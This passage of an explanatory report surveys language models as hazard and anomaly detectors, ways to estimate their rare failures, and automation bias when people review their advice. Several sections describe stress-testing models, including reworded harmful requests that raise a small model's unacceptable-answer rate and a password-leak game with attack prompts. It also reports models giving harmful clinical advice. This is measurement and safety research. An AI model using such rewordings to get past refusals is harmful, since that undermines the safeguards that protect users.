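Combining all six judges helped little because their errors overlapped. The share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged was 0.81 for the best judge and only 0.85 for all six combined. Adding a program that checked fixed rules helped more. A majority of the judges caught 87% of the errors and the program caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The program caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong medical codes, all of which the majority of judges caught. We can't tell from this study how many false alarms the program would add, because the correct runs Ghafouri used had all passed the program's checks already.

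### Results on live data

Tests with invented readings and planted errors make misses easy to count, but real records are often incomplete when someone has to decide. The most useful trial of a language model on live data is about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) ran their system in two San Diego emergency departments from 1 May to 15 June 2024. It processed records as they arrived, but staff did not see its alerts.

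A conventional model called COMPOSER gave each patient a risk score every hour, and a score above 0.75 raised an alarm. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model Mixtral 8x7B searched the clinical notes for signs such as fever or low blood pressure. A formula then used these signs to rank 19 possible conditions. In this range, the system raised an alarm only if severe sepsis was in the top five and the notes suggested a bacterial infection.

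Of 754 visits, 139 involved sepsis. COMPOSER alone and the combined system each caught 70.8% of these cases, but the share of alarms that were real rose from 25.1% with COMPOSER alone to 58.2% with the combined system. Simply asking the language model whether a patient had sepsis worked much less well. In a test on earlier records, this approach caught 34.4% of cases, and 35.1% of its alarms were real.

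The improvement may be smaller than it looks. For patients with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but for other patients, it counted as false only if severe sepsis was ranked first. However, two doctors on the research team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so some of these alarms could have been useful.

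Sepsis was not rare in this trial either, because the researchers included only patients whose risk score had exceeded 0.5. If 1% of patients had sepsis and the system's error rates stayed the same, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. The trial also can't show whether the alerts would have helped patients.

Such results are comparable only if alarms are counted the same way. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examines a widely used conventional model. Its alerts were correct 14.5% of the time when counted by hospital stay, but about 4% of the time when counted by individual prediction, or one correct alert for every 24 false ones.

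A low share of real alerts can still be acceptable if there are few alerts overall. *P-WIN deployment* describes another conventional model, which ran silently in a children's intensive care unit. It detected 8 of 10 cardiac arrests and produced 0.21 alerts per patient per day, of which 4% were real. At that rate, a 20-bed unit would get about four alerts a day and a real one about every six days.

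### How to choose an alarm threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is present, C the cost of a false alarm and L the extra loss from missing a real danger. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × L, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The alarm is worth raising if

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose stopping a fuel delivery needlessly costs $20,000 and missing a real danger costs $1 million. Stopping is then worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 2%, so an alarm with a 9% chance of being real is well worth acting on. If the danger occurred on only 1 day in 10,000, about 1% of the same model's alarms would be real. Acting on them over 10,000 days would prevent about $1 million in losses but cost $2 million in needless stoppages.

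This calculation requires calibrated probabilities. If a model produces only a score, the organisation can try several thresholds on past data and add up the losses from misses and false alarms at each. The data must include a realistic share of quiet periods. A model that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm" has no threshold to adjust. The yes-or-no forecasts of armed conflict had the same weakness.

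*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* shows the trade-off in a live hospital test with 2,625 patients, of whom about 3% deteriorated. It compares a conventional model, which has red and amber alerts, with NEWS2, a fixed scoring system based on vital signs. The published percentages imply roughly these counts, assuming one alarm per patient:

| Alarm | Deteriorations caught, out of 86 | False alarms |
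|---|---|---|
| Model, red alert | 12 | 8 |
| Model, amber alert | 17 | 21 |
| NEWS2, score of 9 or more | 15 | 52 |
| NEWS2, score of 7 or more | 33 | 172 |

The amber alert is clearly better than NEWS2 at a threshold of 9, since it catches slightly more cases with fewer than half the false alarms. NEWS2 at a threshold of 7 catches 21 more cases than the red alert but raises 164 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a case is worse than about eight false alarms. That judgement should take into account the effect of false alarms on staff, who may stop responding if there are too many.

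### When is a simpler tool better?

A fixed rule is usually the better tool if engineers can define the danger in advance. At Buncefield, a rule could have raised an alarm if petrol was flowing into a tank whose displayed level had not changed for ten minutes. The alarm would have sounded at about 03:15, more than two hours before Tank 912 overflowed. Such a rule costs almost nothing to run and always produces the same result from the same readings.

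If the danger is an unusual pattern that nobody can specify, but there are good records of normal operation, a conventional anomaly detector is a strong choice. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared language models with conventional detectors on simulated spacecraft faults in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*. On data from several sensors, the language models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 were right about 41% to 57% of the time, close to guessing. Their best average F1 score was 0.57, compared with over 0.9 for GCAD, a detector trained on normal data. Half of the test data were faulty, so labelling everything as faulty would have scored 0.67. On single sensors, however, the language models did better than GCAD, with average scores of up to 0.71 against 0.32.

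Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3 on a recording of a real satellite fault from July 2022. It detected the fault promptly but raised two false alarms in the preceding 1,000 seconds. At that rate, operators would get more than 170 false alarms a day. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt removed both false alarms, though one recording is too little to show that this would work reliably.

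Conventional detectors can also raise too many false alarms. In an industrial control test reported in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), one such detector flagged 19.5% of time windows as attacks when nothing was wrong, while a system that included a language model raised no false alarms. That result can't be attributed to the language model alone, because fixed rules decided when to call it and a filter removed physically implausible reports.

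Language models have the clearest advantage when the evidence is in text, as with the clinical notes in San Diego or the shift notes at Buncefield. They can also explain what another tool has detected. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied hard landings using recordings of 704 Airbus A320 flights. A conventional classifier estimated whether a landing was hard, and a language model used that result to make its own judgement and suggest causes in how the pilot handled the aircraft.

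A language model can also write the detector. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 revise a short program about 100 times in an hour, scoring each version on artificial faults added to normal data. The resulting detectors ranked first more often than any established method on the main benchmark, and they run on an ordinary processor without a language model. Engineers can read such a program line by line and test it on their own plant's records before connecting it to an alarm.

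## Can a model's own rare failures be estimated?

A language model that monitors a fuel depot for rare dangers can itself have rare failures. It might read the gauge records correctly thousands of times and then miss a stuck gauge for no obvious reason. The common complaint that language models fail unpredictably covers several different faults, and researchers can measure each of them.

### What "unpredictable" means in numbers

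The simplest fault is inconsistency, when a model gives different answers to the same question. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists how often all of several repeated trials succeed as one measure of it. OpenAI used this measure for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis with real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

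That figure alone doesn't show how much the answers vary. A model with a 91% chance of success on every attempt would get about 62% of the questions right five times running. A model that always solved the same 62.5% of the questions and always failed on the rest would score the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the two cases with a consistency score for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed:

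Consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that always fails on the same questions is easier to manage, because its users can learn which questions to avoid.

A model's failure rate can also depend on how a request is worded. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 requests that a model ought to refuse, 25 times each, without changing their meaning. For one request, the worst rewording raised the chance that Phi-4, a small open model, would give an unacceptable answer from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 5.

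Errors on easy questions are harder to notice. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares models on tasks they almost always get right, and reports failure rates that differed by up to 2.4 times even among models with over 99.9% accuracy. At its low setting, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time, or about 1 in 3,900, so it would get a perfect score on a 1,000-question test about three times in four. Engineers are also less likely to check an answer that looks easy.

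The last fault is guessing instead of admitting ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, which asks each of its 3,000 factual questions once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm calls the result the "hallucination rate":

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

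In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall in the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. It had changed the set of questions in October, so the rise may not be a real deterioration. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The hallucination rate is a share of only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so it doesn't show how often the model was wrong overall. That can be estimated from the model's accuracy and the benchmark's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. An engineer who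 can check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon would be safer for someone who can't.

### Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose a dangerous mistake has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per query. The chance of seeing it at least once in a 500-query test is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

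If a model makes a certain mistake once in every 10,000 queries, a test of 500 queries has about a 95% chance of missing it. At a million queries a day, the mistake would happen about 100 times a day, and a depot that consulted the model every minute would get about 53 a year. By the rule of three, a test of 500 queries that finds no mistakes shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 167.

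Most tests also take only one answer per question, so they miss failures that depend on the random choice of words. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 requests that the models should refuse. They took one answer to each request, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

| Model | Requests with an unacceptable answer, one answer each | With at least one in 10,000 answers |
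|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe in the first test but not in the second. However, the second test required over 3 million answers per model and would still miss most failures that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring.

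### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer answers. The tester draws answers from an altered model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration. In the version that Angell and colleagues use, the steps are:

1. Define the failure, and choose a judge that marks each answer x as h(x) = 1 for a failure or 0 otherwise. Here the judge is another language model.
2. Make an altered copy of the model in which the failure is common.
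3. Sample k answers from the altered copy.
4. For each answer, calculate p(x), the probability that the original model would have written it, and q(x), the probability that the altered copy would. Both come from multiplying the probabilities of the tokens.
5. Average the failures, each weighted by p(x) ÷ q(x):

Estimated failure probability = (1 ÷ k) × sum of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Suppose the altered copy fails on 250 of 500 answers, and each failing answer was 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no failures.

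Angell and colleagues altered the model with activation steering. They recorded the model's internal activations on examples with and without the unwanted behaviour and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes makes the behaviour more likely.

The weights are reliable only if the altered copy produces every important kind of failure. For example, a model might have two kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the altered copy might make only the first kind common. About 39 out of 40 runs of 500 samples would then contain no failures of the second kind, and the estimate would be half the true value. In the other run, a single failure of the second kind would make the estimate about 20 times too high. The method is correct on average, but a tester who ran it once would probably underestimate the risk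 and see no sign of the error.

Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by keeping the altered copy close to the original. They either blend the two models' token probabilities or use the altered copy for the first few words of an answer and the original for the rest. Their estimates generally agreed with those from sampling 10,000 answers directly, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

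That comparison is a weak check at the lowest probabilities. If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, but more than a third of such samples contain none. The researchers left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. Some of their estimates are below 1 in a billion, and nothing in the study could confirm those.

The judge's errors also limit how low an estimate can go. If it wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 good answers as failures, a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will look 11 times as high. The study covers single questions to small models that don't reason before answering. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

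*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique that does not need the altered copy. It cuts a model's answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the change using a rule that favours extreme answers. After many such changes, it reweights the results to recover the original probabilities. The researchers used it to estimate how often a very small model that writes children's stories produced text that was hard to read, and were able to generate millions of samples. Testing large models this way would take much more computation.

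### Approaching the failure in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe RARETRAP, a method that needs only a model's replies and so works on rented models. They applied it to replies that ran to 20,000 tokens or more and to replies that repeated themselves endlessly. For long replies, it works like this:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each reply.
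2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest of those replies sets a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts until there are 1,000 again. Reject any change that takes the reply below the threshold, and accept the others at rates that preserve the original mix of prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the replies reach 20,000 tokens.
5. Multiply together 0.1 for each completed stage and the share of the final replies that reached the target.

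For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a reply that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 queries, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such reply.

At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.4 reached the limit on about 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of those cases, its hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and it returned no text.

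The estimates depend heavily on the prompts. Each prompt was a string of 40 tokens that a random procedure assembled from the vocabulary of a small helper model, so few of them would resemble an engineer's questions. Switching to a different helper model changed the mix of prompts and with it the results:

| Model | Failure | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
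| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Very long reply | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Endless repetition | 5.7% | 0.61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Very long reply | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Endless repetition | 5.0% | 0.09% |

The two models repeated themselves about equally often with the first set of prompts, but Nemotron did so seven times as often as Qwen with the second. The largest change was in an older Nemotron model, whose rate of very long replies fell from 54.5% to 0.93% when the prompts came from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary instead of its own.

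Eshra and colleagues say the figures are for comparing models on the same prompts and don't estimate how often the failures would happen in use. They compared four of the estimates with direct sampling and found close agreement, but make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

### Predicting the worst case from the highest scores

Extreme-value extrapolation estimates how bad the worst of many queries will be from the worst of a few. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query can have a measurable chance of causing a failure even if it hasn't caused one yet. The method has four steps:

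1. Measure the failure probability p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them:

   ln(share of queries that score at least s) = a × s + b

4. For n queries in use, set the share to 1/n, which gives s = −(ln n + b) ÷ a. Convert back with p = exp(−exp(−s)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values such as the highest flood in a century. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in a million (10⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the line implies that it will fall by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 460 for the worst query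 in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

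Sampling enough answers to measure each request's failure probability, p, would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly substituted the probability of one particular bad answer. Importance sampling can give better estimates. Angell and colleagues estimated the failure probabilities for 30% of their reworded requests and used them to predict how likely the highest failure probability among the rest was to exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close, but both groups came from the same set of requests.

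### Can training make the worst case easier to forecast?

The straight-line forecast fails if the queries in deployment include a dangerous kind that the test lacked. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that makes up one in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100. The forecast can also be wrong if the highest scores follow a curve instead of a line, or if ten scores are too few to estimate the line precisely.

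They tested this on real prompts, using conversations marked as toxic from a public collection, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

No forecaster can infer the risk of a rare kind of prompt if the common ones contain no information about it, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" group and a large "deployment" group, used the test scores to forecast the worst deployment scores, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

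One experiment used a game in which a small model must never reveal a password. Test groups of 44 prompts usually lacked the most effective attacks, which made up 0.32% of all prompts. Training with the new method reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold on new passwords. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk on the same prompts, reduced the error less than 6-fold. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. The new method did no better than ordinary training there, with a 14-fold reduction against 15-fold, but it did better after a further statistical correction to both.

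A model's failures can also become easier to predict because they become more likely. In an early version of the password experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by allowing only adjustments that would lower a risk score, and both the risk and the forecast error then fell.

They also made a version that changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and the new prompts were all of the same kinds as those in training. The method is promising for dangers that developers can already sample, which excludes a power plant's first encounter with a new kind of fault.

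### How the choice of score changes the best method

Parulekar and Liu compared several methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion on three very small language models. Earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities by running the models on more than 4 billion random inputs.

Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event and gave an estimate of zero. Two methods that work on the model's internal activations instead of its text avoided this problem. One approaches the event in stages, as RARETRAP does, and its estimates were centred closer to the true probability. The other tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest events.

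When Parulekar and Liu set their adjustable score to penalize underestimates and overestimates about equally, the staged method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates more, the method that estimated too high did best. A safety team therefore has to decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it before it can choose the best estimator.

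### Why the figures don't carry over to a plant in trouble

Software engineers have long defined reliability for a particular pattern of use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define it for a language model as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under an operational profile. The profile is the mix of inputs that users send, and the overall failure rate is an average weighted by that mix:

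Overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of input of (share of inputs × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose 999 queries in 1,000 come from a plant in its normal state, where the model fails on 1 query in 10,000. The other query comes from a plant in an unusual state, where the model fails on 1 query in 10. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 5,000, and a test of 500 queries drawn in the same proportions would show no failures about 90% of the time.

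Suppose something goes wrong and the operators ask 20 questions in an hour. The chance that all 20 answers will be sound is 99.6% if calculated from the overall rate, but 12% at the rate that applies to the plant's actual state. Both calculations treat the answers as independent, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do by assuming that each task starts in a new session. In a continuing conversation, one wrong diagnosis could affect every later answer.

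A more precise estimate of the 1 in 5,000 figure wouldn't help these operators, because the figure applies to ordinary days. The same objection applies to any reliability target for an automatic controller tested on a different mix of demands from the one it will face. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial release can bring the test queries closer to real use, though not if use changes over time. At Buncefield, a trial in the autumn of 2005 would have included several stuck gauges but no overflowing tank.

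A small change in the mix of queries can be enough to make a forecast inaccurate. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough queries, two mixes that are almost identical by standard measures can have worst cases that differ by any amount. In the password game, testing only with the mildest prompts raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch removed most of the added error, but it required samples of the harsher prompts.

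A plant could sample unusual states from its simulator and incident records, and estimate the model's failure rate in each one. Those rates would be much more useful in an emergency than an overall average. They would still cover only the states that somebody had thought to simulate or that had already occurred, so a hazard missing from the plant's risk assessment would probably be missing from the model's tests too.

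## Does human review make a model's advice safe?

An engineer who reads a model's report can correct a missing hazard or a wrong probability only if they have time to check, know the system well enough to judge it without the report, and have some way to notice what the report leaves out. The usual defence of unreliable advice, that a qualified person makes the decision, depends on these conditions.

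Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of a depot's hazards, and a model would find 65%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 15% × 35%, or about 5%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues more generally that imperfect models' advice can improve safety as long as the models don't overlook the same things as people. For example, an engineer might forget about static electricity, and a model that writes a long answer might mention it.

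But the engineer has to search just as thoroughly after reading the model's list as before. The model misses 35% of hazards, and the engineer needs to find at least 57% of those. Otherwise, together they miss more than 15% of all hazards, and the depot would be better off without the model. So the model's value depends a lot on how much its advice changes the reviewer's judgement.

### Accepting wrong answers and trusting silence

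Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as happened at Buncefield.

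Errors of commission are easier to study, because researchers can give people a wrong answer and see who accepts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with mammogram ratings, not a language model's advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

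### What happens when the advice is wrong

Trials with language models have found smaller but still serious effects. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

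Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. The trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

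Stein cites a 2023 trial of diagnostic AI that did make this comparison. Accurate advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce the damage. The share of flawed advice at which the gains and losses balance is

Break-even share = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

which comes to between 20% and 28% here. A model that is wrong less often than that would improve average accuracy. But if it is wrong mainly about rare dangers, its users could do better on average and still miss more of the cases that kill people.

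Errors that arise naturally may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics where staff had asked ChatGPT-4o for feedback on their notes. A panel of physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 of the consultations. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, or 58% in total. They accepted good advice less readily, and the feedback led them to reduce a risk in their own notes in only 118 cases, about a fifth of those where the notes contained one.

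The two rates are not directly comparable. In 37 cases, the model omitted a critical alternative diagnosis, and a clinician who "adopted" that omission may simply not have thought of the diagnosis. Follow-up reviews found no harm to patients.

Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) similarly reports that people using a language model did better at routine security tasks, such as spotting phishing emails. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against sophisticated attackers, they sometimes followed its wrong suggestions.

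### Where advice helps and where people ignore it

People often make better decisions with a model's help. In *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design* (Uddin, Albert and Tamanna, 2024), 162 engineering students looked for hazards at the design stage of construction, and those with ChatGPT found about 40% more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, 85% of the students with a model identified a rare blood vessel disease, and none of the others did.

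In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), working with a model reduced false alarms among 34 people trying to detect phishing emails and reduced missed attacks among 24 people trying to detect network intrusions. Participants also improved when they later worked alone, so using the model did not immediately make them dependent on it.

Qualified doctors can benefit too. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference materials and 82% to 85% with the model. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

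In that trial, the model was right about the cases more often than the average physician, so deferring to it usually helped. Beginners have the most to gain from such a model, but they were also the most easily misled in the mammogram experiment. For an experienced plant engineer, deferring may not help, because the model may have much less information about that particular plant than the engineer does.

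The largest trial found no clear benefit to patients. The Kenyan clinics' first tool gave feedback only on request, and the clinics wanted one that would step in at key moments without tiring staff with alerts (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the new version in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who are trained practitioners but not physicians. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

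Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and treatment plans. The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. The same clinics had therefore accepted harmful advice in one study and disregarded good advice in another. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn of both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection when engineers use language models to design safety-critical systems.

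Even a trial of this size could not show how the advice affects rare harms. Fourteen patients in one group and 17 in the other were hospitalised or died. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

Some professionals seem to keep their own judgement. For its *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, followed analysts at a security operations centre. Only 4% of their requests to ChatGPT-4 asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, because they preferred evidence and context. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a few serious errors could still have passed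 from the chatbot to the doctors.

### The competence shadow

None of these trials measured how well experienced engineers find hazards that a model missed. But Siddique theorizes that reading a model's analysis narrows an engineer's thinking, and attributes this "competence shadow" to four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Effect on the engineer | Share of ability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Thinks mainly of hazards that fit the model's categories | 0.8 |
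| Attention | Spends most of the time checking the list, which is a bounded task, instead of looking for gaps | 0.3 |
| Self-doubt | Drops some hazards because the model didn't list them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Gets 24 hours instead of 40, because managers saw the model finish a draft in minutes | 0.6 |

Multiplying the four shares gives about 0.10, so an engineer who would find 85% of hazards working alone would find less than 9% of those the model missed. That is far below the 57% needed to make the model worthwhile in the earlier example.

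These values are Siddique's own estimates, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Siddique describes them as illustrative and calls for experiments to replace them.

The theory covers four ways of dividing the work, and Siddique estimates the share of hazards found with each, compared with 85% for an engineer alone. If the model writes a first analysis for people to review, as in many tools for writing hazard analyses, the estimate is 68%. If people and the model analyse the system separately and merge their results, it is 88%. If the model does only clerical work, such as formatting and cross-referencing, it is 84%. If an engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the model what is missing, it is 90%.

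The first two figures come from these formulas:

Model first = m + (1 − m) × [1 − (1 − r × h)ᵏ]

Independent = 1 − c × b − (1 − c) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of hazards the model finds (0.65), h is the share an engineer finds (0.85), k is the number of engineers, and r is the share of ability that remains after the four mechanisms (0.10). In the second formula, c × b is the share of hazards that fall in a blind spot common to people and the model (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12).

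Siddique's 68% figure assumes one engineer, while the 88% figure assumes three and leaves out time pressure. This table uses the same number of engineers for both arrangements, and the last column cuts the time by 40% for both.

| Engineers | Model first | Independent, full time | Independent, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 84% | 76% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% | 85% |

On equal terms, the independent arrangement still does better, but by 8 to 12 points instead of 20. That lead depends on the estimate of how much seeing the model's output first reduces an engineer's ability. With one engineer and no time pressure on the independent arrangement, the model-first arrangement would do better if the engineer kept more than about 65% of their ability.

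The formulas also have some faults. Only the independent formula subtracts 12 points for shared blind spots, so one engineer and a model score 84%, slightly below the engineer alone, even though adding a second list can't remove hazards from the first. Siddique also writes that the model-first arrangement matches an unaided engineer once the model finds 74% of hazards, but the model-first formula puts that threshold at 84%. That formula also treats several reviewers of the same draft as independent of one another. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) cites evidence that giving everyone the same AI advice makes their reasoning more alike, which would make extra reviewers less useful than the table suggests.

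Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see the model's opinion before or after giving their own answer, though with diagnoses instead of hazards. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted the model scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who saw it first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This does not refute Siddique, who assumes the model is worse than the engineer. In the trial, the model was better than the physicians, so its influence mostly helped them.

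The trial also found that physicians' answers influenced the model's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. Telling the model to disregard the physician's answers did not always work. Siddique allows for this effect by assuming that a model loses 30% of its ability to find new hazards when it starts from an engineer's list. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving the model only the description of the system, then comparing the model's list with their own.

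### Slow reviews have their own risks

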